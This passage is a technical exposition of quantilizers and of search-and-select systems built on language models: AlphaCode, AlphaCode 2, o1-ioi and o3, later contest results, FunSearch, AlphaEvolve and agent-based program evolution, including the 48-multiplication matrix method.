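Divergence has two weaknesses as a measure. First, it is not suited to comparing different search methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to score well, needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain. The best-of-n formula, like the coverage curves, also doesn't cover loops that feed their winners back into the prompt. Second, low divergence doesn't ensure that a high score reflects real quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed,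 a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence by making a few extreme outputs slightly more common.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to cap optimisation pressure. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains that a system that maximises its expected score can reach unintended solutions when the score omits something its operators care about. A quantilizer instead ranks the base model's outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Its divergence from the base model is log(1/q), or 4.6 for the top 1%.

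The guarantee holds because choosing from the top fraction q makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base model. If the score misses some harms, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base model's. With the simulator bug, a 1% quantilizer picks a buggy candidate 1% of the time, however many candidates the loop generates. In the normal example, its expected quality is about 1.9, against 2.3 for the best of 1,000. *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that users can adjust the fraction to suit their tolerance for risk.

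Choosing the best of n samples imposes a similar cap, since it makes no output more than n times as likely as in a single draw. With n = 100, it also picks a buggy candidate about 1% of the time, and the expected quality is about 1.8. Keeping n small therefore gives much of the protection. A quantilizer adds a fixed limit that holds even when the loop has generated millions of candidates.

The guarantee depends on the base model. If the model already causes serious harm once in 1,000 outputs, a cap of 100 times that rate still allows serious harm in one output in 10. *When to use quantilization* points out that the guarantee also requires that whatever the score omits is never a benefit. Otherwise, hidden benefits and harms could average to zero in the base model, and selection could keep large harms while discarding the benefits.

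The cap limits discovery. If the base model gives a right answer once in a million samples, a 1% quantilizer gives it at most once in 10,000. Finding such rare answers is the main reason to run a large search loop, so a loop that looks for them needs an evaluator accurate enough to work without the cap.

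## AlphaCode and contest programming: sampling at scale, then filtering

Each problem in a programming contest comes with a statement of several paragraphs and one or two worked examples. The contestant submits a program, and a server judges it by running it on hidden tests, with limits on time and memory. Wrong submissions are penalized, so a contestant can submit only a few programs. A search loop can run programs on the worked examples any number of times, but those examples catch only some wrong programs.

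AlphaCode was the first system to do about as well as an average entrant in programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system generates up to a million programs per problem and narrows them to ten submissions.

### From a million programs to ten

The researchers trained language models of up to 41 billion parameters on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub. They then fine-tuned the models on CodeContests, their own collection of contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions. During fine-tuning, the prompt indicated whether each solution was correct, so at contest time the researchers could always prompt for a correct one. All the training data predated the problems in the evaluation.

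For a new problem, the model writes up to a million programs. To keep them varied, the scaffold prompts for half in Python and half in C++, and adds random topic tags and a random difficulty rating to each prompt. Contestants can't see a problem's real tags and rating, but random values worked better than none.

AlphaCode then runs every program on the examples in the problem statement and discards those that fail, about 99% of the total. Thousands can remain, many of them different ways of writing the same method. A separate model writes extra test inputs, and AlphaCode clusters the programs that give the same outputs on all of them. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. AlphaCode submits one program from the largest cluster, then one from the next largest, and so on up to ten. Li and colleagues found this order worked best, perhaps because programs can be wrong in many different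 ways while correct ones behave alike. The method can go wrong when many samples share a mistake.

AlphaCode generates and selects programs in a single pass without feeding test results back to the model, so it comes close to the independent sampling that the simplest theory assumes.

### Solve rates and contest placings

The table gives the share of problems that the 41-billion-parameter model solved with at most ten submissions each. The validation set had 117 problems, and the test set had 165 later ones.

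| Problems and selection method | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, example tests only | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| Validation, with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| Test, example tests only | 15.6% | 23.2% | 27.7% | – |
| Test, with clustering | 16.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% | – |

Each tenfold increase in samples per problem raised the solve rate by a few percentage points. With clustering, going from 100,000 samples per problem to a million took about 105 million extra programs across the validation set and solved about three more problems.

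When Li and colleagues chose the ten submissions at random, without filtering or clustering, the solve rate did not rise with the number of programs sampled. Ten random picks from a million samples are no better than ten samples, so a larger pool helps only when the evaluator selects from it. Even with filtering and clustering, the solve rate was far below what they would have reached by submitting every program.

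In tests with a smaller model of one billion parameters, pre-training on GitHub code raised the solve rate more than a hundredfold increase in samples did. The model solved 12.4% of problems with 1,000 samples when it had this pre-training, and 10.5% with 100,000 samples when it did not.

Li and colleagues also entered AlphaCode's programs in ten December 2021 contests on Codeforces, a programming competition site, after the contests had ended. With a limit of ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode placed in the top 54.3% on average, slightly below the median, and needed an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. This placing depends on simulated time penalties, and with the maximum penalty it would have been in the top 77.2%. Without the submission limit, AlphaCode rose to the top 48.8% but used an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

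### Example tests, hidden tests and false positives

The worked examples are a proxy evaluator because they cover so few cases. Li and colleagues illustrate the format with the problem Backspace, which asks whether typing one string, with some letters replaced by presses of the backspace key, can produce another. Its example has four cases with the answers yes, no, no and yes, so a program that guessed at random would pass one time in 16. The problem also allows strings of 100,000 characters and gives the program two seconds, so a correct but slow program could pass the short example and fail the hidden tests.

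With a million samples per problem, the largest model wrote at least one program that passed the example tests for 108 of the 117 validation problems. AlphaCode solved about 40 of those. For the rest, either none of the programs was correct or AlphaCode didn't select a correct one.

The hidden tests in a dataset can also be too weak. Codeforces doesn't display long test cases in full, so the tests Li and colleagues could collect from it were incomplete. They took 50 problems that a model had apparently solved, read one accepted program for each, and found that 62% were wrong. This is a share of accepted programs, whereas the false-positive rate defined earlier is a share of wrong ones. The same check found that 60% were wrong on APPS, an older set of programming problems, and 30% on HumanEval.

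To close the gaps, the researchers altered existing test inputs, for example by changing a number or swapping characters. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. The average number of tests per problem rose from about 12 to 204. They also dropped evaluation problems with too few tests. After these changes, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%.

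Slow programs remained a problem. Another 42% of the accepted programs gave the right answers but would have exceeded the time or memory limits. The solve rates in the table may therefore be too high, although the contest placings come from Codeforces' own tests. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) found similar slowness in correct AlphaCode solutions to 22 problems. On the largest inputs the problem statements allow, more than a third of the C++ programs and five of the 22 Python programs ran for more than five seconds. Most of the comparable human programs finished in well under one second.

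### AlphaCode 2 and the exchange of samples for skill

In December 2023, DeepMind replaced the original models with versions of Gemini Pro, a much stronger general model, fine-tuned on contest problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system that again wrote up to a million programs, discarded about 95% of them with the example tests and kept the ten largest clusters. The main addition was a second fine-tuned copy of Gemini Pro, which estimated how likely each program was to be correct. The system then submitted the best program from each cluster.

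On 77 problems from 12 contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43%, against 25% for AlphaCode, and placed at about the 85th percentile of entrants. It needed about 100 samples per problem to match what AlphaCode did with a million. If 95% of samples fail the example tests, 100 samples leave about five on average, fewer than the ten permitted submissions, so there was little left to select. Most of the improvement at that sample count therefore probably came from better proposals. This fits the theory of exact checking, in which a better model reaches the same result with fewer attempts.

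AlphaCode 2 still solved more problems with more samples, gaining roughly the same number for each tenfold increase. The AlphaCode 2 Technical Report described the system as "too costly to operate at scale" and heavily dependent on filtering out bad programs.

### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined whether a more capable model could do without this hand-built machinery. OpenAI started with o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, which could also run code as it worked. It trained o1 further on programming to make o1-ioi, and entered that system in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main world programming contest for school students. The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and earn partial credit for solving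 subtasks, which are easier versions of the problem.

The o1-ioi system resembled AlphaCode. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask and clustered them by their outputs on 256 generated inputs. It then ranked the clusters using tests and a learned scoring function, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points, better than about half of the contestants, while 50 programs chosen at random from the same pool would have scored 156 on average. Submitting 10,000 programs per problem, with no selection, would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The pool therefore contained enough correct programs for a gold medal, but the selection method did not pick enough of them within 50 submissions.

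OpenAI later ran o3, a successor with more reinforcement learning, on the same six problems. It scored 396 points within the 50-submission limit, with no clustering, learned scorer or separate prompts for subtasks. In simulated Codeforces contests, o1-ioi alone was rated 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without that method.

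The result is good evidence that training can replace a great deal of hand-made search, but o3 still used some search. For the IOI problems, OpenAI drew 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 also often tests its work before answering. On some problems it writes a slow, simple program as well as a fast one and compares their outputs on small inputs. Because a single answer can include this kind of generate-and-test loop, o3's score doesn't measure how well it solves problems without testing. The comparison also doesn't show how much the o1-ioi selection method would have improved o3's results.

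### Contest results since 2025

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the judge accepted the first submission on 11 problems but rejected eight on the hardest before accepting the ninth. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. OpenAI said that it had not trained any model specifically for the contest or built a special harness. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a gold-level result for its Gemini model at the same contest, including a problem that no university team solved.

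At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher described the system as a model with a small harness for using more computation during the contest. It solved three problems quickly and needed several attempts over hours for the other two. By then the model contributed most of the performance, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the harness added without a run that omits it.

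AtCoder also runs contests on optimisation problems, which have a numerical score and no single correct answer. The Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour contest of this kind with ALE-Agent, a scaffold around GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports that the agent finished ahead of 804 human entrants at a cost of about $1,300.

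In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), who work with open models, report scores for single answers separately from those for the full system. They tested ten models on IOI 2025, where a gold medal required 438 points out of 600. With one program per problem, the best model, GLM-5.2, averaged 396, so none of the ten would have won gold. The comparison left out the leading closed models.

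Several of them win gold when a loop selects among their answers. The open model gpt-oss-120b averaged about 244 points with single answers in that test. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, took the same model past the gold threshold by generating many programs, clustering them by behaviour and ranking the clusters. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a smaller model that averaged about 223 points with single answers. Its loop also reached gold level, by writing 40 programs per round for up to 50 rounds on each subtask and putting the judge's earlier verdicts into the next prompt.

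Ficek and colleagues built a similar loop called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the scaffold submits ten that differ from one another. The next prompt contains the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs. Their small model, Nano-CC, shows the contributions of training and search:

- the original model scored 130 points with single answers;
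- training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised this to 280;
- reinforcement learning raised it to 291;
- five rounds of GenCorrect raised it to 468.

Training and the loop therefore added similar amounts, 161 and 177 points. A much larger model, Ultra-CC, scored 304 with single answers but 502 with GenCorrect. It was 17 points behind Nano-CC after the first round and finished 34 ahead, so the two models' similar single-answer scores poorly predicted how well they would do in the loop.

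The loop also benefits from the IOI's partial credit. On the ICPC problems, where a program either passes everything or gets nothing, Ultra-CC rose from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail verdicts give the model less information, as expected from the theory of partial scores. Their IOI figures don't separate the effect of partial-score feedback from the effect of the 40 extra submissions.

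In August 2026, the group ran an adapted Ultra-CC during IOI 2026, before the problems became public and under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4, while the top human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also gives Xu's score. The run was unofficial, without IOI supervision, and used up to 760 high-end graphics processors, far more computing power than the contestants had.

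To prepare for the live contest, the researchers accepted a weaker model so they could make more attempts. They compressed Ultra-CC to generate text 3.7 times as fast, but its single-answer score on IOI 2025 fell from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points. They also enlarged the final round to 1,000 programs per problem and ranked the programs by running them on generated tests. Five later runs of the standard GenCorrect procedure on the same problems averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score is within that range, so we can't tell from it whether the larger final round helped.

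## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: evolving programs against a score

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) put their best programs back into the prompt and keep improving them, whereas AlphaCode samples its programs independently. AlphaCode works on contest problems that somebody has already solved, but FunSearch and AlphaEvolve often work on problems whose best possible answer is unknown. For these problems, the evaluator measures how good a result is, for example by counting the points in a set or the multiplications in an algorithm.

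### Why the search runs over programs

Users of these systems often want a mathematical object, such as a large set of vectors with a certain property. FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", alters a program that generates the object instead of changing the object directly, such as by adding or removing one vector at a time.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, argue that most objects worth finding are highly structured, so a program can describe them far more briefly than a list. One set they found contains 237,984 vectors of 24 entries each. Listing it takes nearly six million digits, but the program that generates it has only a few lines. A language model is much more likely to write a few correct lines than six million correct digits, and changing one line can alter thousands of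 vectors at once without destroying the pattern. Levin's universal search also favours short programs, but it enumerates them without guidance.

Evolving a program that prints an object works less well when the object has no pattern, because no short program can print it. For such objects, AlphaEvolve instead evolves programs that search for the object.

### FunSearch on the cap set problem

A cap set is a collection of vectors, which here are lists of n digits that are each 0, 1 or 2. No three different vectors in the collection may add up to zero in every position, where sums wrap around so that 3 counts as 0. In two dimensions, the vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 02 would break the rule, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 03, which counts as 00. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

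Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Dimension 8 has 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that there are about 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to enumerate.

FunSearch uses a fixed **skeleton**, a program that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that doesn't break the cap-set rule. The language model can change only the **priority function**, which takes a vector and returns a number. The skeleton produces a valid cap set whatever the priority function, so the size of the set is an exact score. The search began with a function that returns the same number for every vector. If the skeleton breaks ties in numerical order, that function yields the vectors made up only of 0s and 1s, because any vector containing a 2 adds up to zero with two earlier ones. In dimension 8 there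 are 256 of them.

To improve the function, FunSearch picks two earlier versions from its database and sorts them by score. The prompt shows the worse one as priority_v0 and the better one as priority_v1, followed by the heading of an empty function called priority_v2, which the model completes. The evaluator then runs the skeleton with the new function, discards the function if it crashes, takes too long or gives invalid output, and otherwise stores it with its score. Two examples worked better than one, and further examples added little.

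FunSearch used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose it over slower models that write better code because it was fast, and they needed on the order of a million samples. A typical run used 15 copies of the model and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors.

A loop that always builds on its best program can get stuck, because small changes to that program may all make it worse even when a very different program would score higher. FunSearch therefore divides its programs among several **islands**, populations that start from copies of the same program and evolve separately. Every four hours, it deletes all the programs on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each of those islands with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island, which gives more promising lines of search more time.

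Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. It picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. With T = 10, a group that scores 20 points more than another is about 7.4 times as likely to be picked. T falls as the island fills up and periodically returns to its starting value, so the preference for high scores repeatedly strengthens and then weakens. Within the chosen group, shorter programs are more likely to be used as examples in the prompt.

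In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any previously known. Earlier records came from combining smaller cap sets in complicated ways, but the skeleton given to FunSearch did not include these methods. Only four of 140 runs reached 512, so a team that ran the system once would probably have reported a failure.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also studied the capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. It is the limit approached by the n-th root of the largest size. The 512 vectors don't improve the best proven lower bound, which was already 2.2180, because the eighth root of 512 is only about 2.18. The researchers instead searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. FunSearch first raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that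 it treated four groups of three coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller space, and reached 2.2202. Every run on this problem beat the old record, but this change to the search produced the largest gain. The gap to the known upper limit of 2.756 is still wide.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that the model uses little knowledge of the problem and is better seen as a source of varied, working programs with an occasional interesting idea. The results were not very sensitive to the choice of model. Both observations count against the competence bound in its simple form, since no single step required the model to know anything about cap sets that mathematicians did not. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also say that the method works best with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a skeleton that isolates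 the part to evolve. They exclude theorem proving because it is unclear how to score a half-finished proof. This matches the theory of search with an exact checker, in which most of the speed comes from partial credit.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve keeps the general plan of FunSearch but gives the model far more to work with (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a starting program and a function called `evaluate`, which runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers that AlphaEvolve tries to maximize. Special comments in the starting program mark the blocks of code that the system may change, and the rest is the skeleton. The marked blocks must run, but they can be as crude as a single line that returns a constant.

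Each cycle has five steps:

1. The database supplies a parent program and several other programs as inspiration.
2. The prompt sampler assembles a prompt from them.
3. A language model writes changes to the parent.
4. The controller applies the changes to make a child program.
5. The evaluators run the child, and the database stores it with its scores.

Many cycles run at once, so that a slow evaluation doesn't hold up the others.

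Besides earlier programs and their scores, the prompt can include instructions, equations or whole research papers that users add. Users can also list alternative phrasings for the system to choose from at random, which makes the candidates more varied. The model can suggest instructions for future prompts too, and AlphaEvolve evolves these instructions in a separate database.

The model usually returns its changes as search-and-replace blocks, each containing an exact passage from the parent program and its replacement. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the program trains an image classifier. The model's response describes the network as too small. One block then replaces the three lines that define the network's layers with six, and a second replaces the training algorithm with a variant. With this format, the model can leave the rest of the file unchanged without copying hundreds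 of lines. For very short programs, AlphaEvolve can have the model rewrite the whole program instead.

AlphaEvolve generates candidate programs with two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces most of them, while the slower, stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better ones.

Evaluation can have stages of increasing difficulty, and a candidate that does badly at one stage doesn't reach the next. Suppose a full evaluation takes 100 hours of computer time and a one-hour test eliminates nine candidates in ten. Evaluating a hundred candidates then takes 1,100 hours instead of 10,000. But the early test may reject a program that would have done well later.

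Some qualities, such as whether a program is simple, are hard to express in code. A separate call to a language model can provide an extra score for these or veto a candidate. That part of the score is a proxy, even when the rest is exact. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising several scores often improved the one they cared about. They suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to work differently, which gives the model a wider range of ideas.

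### MAP-Elites: keeping the best of each kind

The database has to preserve that range. Novikov and colleagues based its design on a combination of islands and MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into a grid by their characteristics and keeps only the best one in each cell.

For the sorting functions described earlier, the grid could use program length and memory use. The numbers below are invented running times in milliseconds.

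| | Short program | Medium program | Long program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little memory | 12 | 9 | empty |
| Much memory | 10 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the model writes a short function that uses little memory and takes 8 milliseconds. It replaces the 12-millisecond function in the top left cell. A search that kept only its two fastest programs would have discarded it, because two stored programs are much faster. A long function that uses much memory and takes 6 milliseconds is rejected, because its cell already holds one that takes 5. Any working function that is long and uses little memory would fill the empty cell.

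A later prompt might show the model both the 4-millisecond program and the new 8-millisecond one, and the model might combine the speed of the first with the economy of the second. The grid prevents the population from filling up with near-copies of the current leader. It is useful to the extent that the chosen characteristics separate different ideas. If every good method for a problem had about the same length and memory use, this grid would keep only one of them.

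### How AlphaEvolve differs from FunSearch

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Evaluation of a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips at once |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
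| Models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the strongest available |
| Prompt | Earlier solutions only | Extensive context and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several if wanted |

The reduction from millions of samples to thousands does not by itself mean a thousandfold gain in efficiency, because evaluating a single AlphaEvolve candidate can take on the order of 100 hours of computing. The row on models matters more for the competence bound. FunSearch needed only small, plausible edits to a short function, which weak models could also write. Coordinated changes to hundreds of lines are harder, and the quality of the base model makes a difference there. A loop may therefore take a system well beyond what its model can do in one answer, but how far it gets still depends on the model.

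### Search mode and generalizer mode

For the same problem, a user can have AlphaEvolve evolve the desired object itself, written out as text, or a function that builds it, as in FunSearch. AlphaEvolve can also evolve a program that searches for the object, an approach its users call **search mode**.

In search mode, each candidate program is given the best object found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds. Its score is the quality of the object it has at the end. If the program can test 10,000 objects a second, one call to the language model leads to ten million tests, which helps explain how a few thousand calls can be enough.

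In search mode, programs score well by improving an already good object, so the best program changes as the search goes on. Novikov and colleagues found that early programs made large gains from a random start, while later ones specialised in fine adjustments to a nearly optimal object. Several such programs run in succession often produced the final record. The last program may therefore be useless from a random start, and the lasting result is the object. They suspect that search programs work better for objects without much symmetry, and that functions that build the object directly work better for highly symmetric ones.

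In **generalizer mode**, the user wants a method that works for every size of a problem. The evaluator runs each candidate program on several sizes and combines the scores, so a program tuned to one size does badly. If the search succeeds, a mathematician may be able to find a general construction in the code. FunSearch had already done something similar with bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin without knowing what comes next. It started from best fit, a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it, and evolved that rule on problems with the same number of items as the smallest of four standard benchmark sets.

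On the smallest set, best fit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 5.30% more. On the largest set, whose problems have many more items than any problem used in the search, best fit used 4.94% more and the evolved rule 2.47% more. The typical evolved rule puts an item in the fullest bin that can hold it only when the fit is very tight. Otherwise it chooses a bin with more room, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will ever fill.

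Held-out tests on larger problems give good evidence that a rule generalises, but only a proof can establish that it holds for all sizes. Even an evaluator that checks sizes 3 to 20 perfectly is only a proxy for the general claim.

### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The method taught in schools multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications of their entries. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven are enough, though his method needs more additions. One of his seven products is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), and each entry of the answer is found by adding and subtracting some of these products.

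Strassen's method doesn't assume that ab = ba, so it still works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. Other methods use fewer than 49, but they don't work when the entries are matrices, so they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. For ordinary numbers, finding a method that can be applied repeatedly and uses fewer than 49 multiplications had been an open problem for 56 years. In arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, an earlier DeepMind system based on reinforcement learning had reached 47.

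A 48-multiplication method computes 48 products, each a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries times a weighted sum of the second matrix's 16 entries. Each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. Each product therefore involves 48 weights, for a total of 2,304. The method is correct if these weights satisfy 4,096 equations, one for every combination of an entry from the first matrix, one from the second and one from the answer.

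AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these weights, rather than proposing them itself. The starting program was a standard optimiser of the kind used to train neural networks, which begins with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the total error in the equations. The evaluator ran each evolved optimiser on several matrix sizes from many random starts. The score combined the fewest multiplications the optimiser reached for each size with the share of starts that reached that number. The share matters because the number of multiplications changes only in whole steps, so an optimiser can improve without lowering it. If one optimiser reaches 49 in two starts out of a hundred and another in twenty, the second gets a better score even though neither has found 48.

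An optimiser works with decimals and stops at weights such as 0.4998, which satisfy the equations only approximately. A small error doesn't prove that an exact method is nearby, because for some problems of this kind, arbitrarily close approximations use fewer multiplications than any exact method. The evaluator therefore rounds each weight to the nearest whole or half number before it accepts the method, so that the result is free of numerical error. The prompt also asked the model for optimisers that produce nearly whole numbers.

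Over 15 successive changes, the model added, among other things, random noise to help the optimiser escape poor solutions, a penalty that pulls weights towards whole and half numbers, and a penalty on very large weights. Many of these are ordinary machine learning techniques. The resulting optimiser found a method with 48 multiplications whose weights include imaginary numbers. It works for both complex and real matrices, although multiplying real matrices this way requires complex arithmetic. Novikov and colleagues say that this result came from a simple starting program, but that they got further on some other sizes by adding their own ideas. The system improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes but only matched the known 23 multiplications for 3 × 3 matrices.

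Going from 49 to 48 scalar multiplications saves little in one matrix multiplication, but the saving compounds when the method is applied recursively. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes six levels of recursion and 48⁶ scalar multiplications, about 12% fewer than 49⁶.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, soon removed the imaginary numbers. If you multiply the first matrix by an invertible matrix V and the second by V's inverse, the two cancel and the product stays the same. Any method therefore belongs to a family of methods with the same number of multiplications but different weights. Dumas and colleagues searched this family for a method whose weights are all ordinary fractions. The method is symmetric under a group of 32 transformations, which shuffle its 48 products within two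 sets, one of 16 and one of 32. They therefore only had to check one product from each set and four transformations that generate the group. The new version works in any number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0.

Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve. This weakens the claim by Novikov and colleagues that AlphaEvolve was the first to reach 48. However, Dumas and colleagues also cite independent work reporting that the earlier method belongs to a different family and needs complex numbers.

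Researchers have since reduced the number of additions and scalings. The fraction-only method by Dumas and colleagues needs 315 of them alongside its 48 products. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a version with 284, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives one with 204. With 204, multiplying two large n × n matrices takes about 7.4 × n^2.792 operations. The best-known variant of Strassen's method takes about 6 × n^2.807, so the new method needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows. The second paper does not claim that its version runs faster on a real computer.

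Theorists also study how low the matrix multiplication exponent can go, using methods that need not be practical. *AlphaEvolve*'s result gives an exponent of 2.792, which was never close to the record. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint from October 2026 that claims an upper bound of 9/4. It also cites a separate paper that used AlphaEvolve to improve the exponent.

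### Replacing the model call with an agent

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the scaffold chooses the examples, and the model writes one answer that it can't test before the evaluator scores it. Newer designs give the model more control. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, replaces this whole step with a coding agent, a model that can read files, run commands and revise its work. The agent decides which earlier programs to study, consults technical documents, edits the code, runs the evaluator as often as it likes and works out why an attempt failed. It adds a new version to the record only if that version is correct and at least as fast as the best so far.

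They tested this on attention, the operation language models use to relate the words of a text to one another. NVIDIA's engineers and the developers of the open-source FlashAttention had spent months tuning it for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for seven days, explored more than 500 ideas and recorded 40 versions. For the form of attention used in text generation, where each word can draw only on earlier words, the final program was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. For the form without this restriction, the gains on short texts were within measurement error.

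One of the agent's changes removed a check that made many parallel threads wait for one another. The program had to rescale its running results whenever a new maximum appeared, and it checked each time whether this was necessary. It now always calculates a scaling factor and uses 1 when no change is needed. The extra arithmetic took less time than the waiting, and the form of attention that benefited most became 8.1% faster.

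The score came from only four text lengths, so the search could have overfitted the program to them. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the program on 80 combinations of text length, batch size and type of attention, most of which the search had never used. The program beat NVIDIA's library on 68 of them and FlashAttention-4 on 74. This is a fairly strong held-out test, although the same company built the system and chose the comparisons.

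Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with three evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. On three programming tasks, with about 11 hours for each on the same hardware, AVO's programs were 22% to 39% faster than the strongest rival's. The researchers credit the gain to the agent itself, which goes too far because AVO also has a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. In a separate 24-hour test with the supervisor off, the program for one of these tasks took 34.6 microseconds instead of 18.4.

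The main runs used a single line of descent, with no islands or grid. In a preliminary test, Chen and colleagues ran eight agents that exchanged programs every four hours and eight that worked alone. The cooperating group's programs were 4% to 13% faster than the best from the eight solo runs, so sharing between populations seems useful even when an agent proposes the programs.

Giving the model more freedom can also cause problems. *AgenticCANN* (2026), which concerns programs for Huawei's Ascend chips, distinguishes the search for a working program from its later refinement. A single model call with a simple repair loop is stable and uses few resources during refinement, but it almost never produces a working program from scratch when the model has seen few examples of the language. A full agent can produce one, but then tends to change the program's structure when it should be making small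 improvements. This suggests using different methods for the two stages.

Other designs evolve what the agent starts with. In *AgentGA* (2026), each member of the population is the initial state for a fresh agent run, and the goal of the search is to find initial states from which agents do well. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) keeps the coding agent fixed and evolves a scored population of written guidance and skills for it. In its experiments, an iteration took roughly 40 to 60 minutes, typically including about 20 minutes to train and test two candidate programs side by side.

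## Trials across many mathematical problems: what was improved and what was not

The 48-multiplication method is one success from a much larger set of attempts. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained about reports of AI results in general: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), who quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements a numerator without a denominator. A few studies, however, report all their attempts.

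Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems that ask for an object better than the best one known. It matched the known object on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, so it fell short on about 5%. One improvement was on the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, which asks how many non-overlapping spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size.

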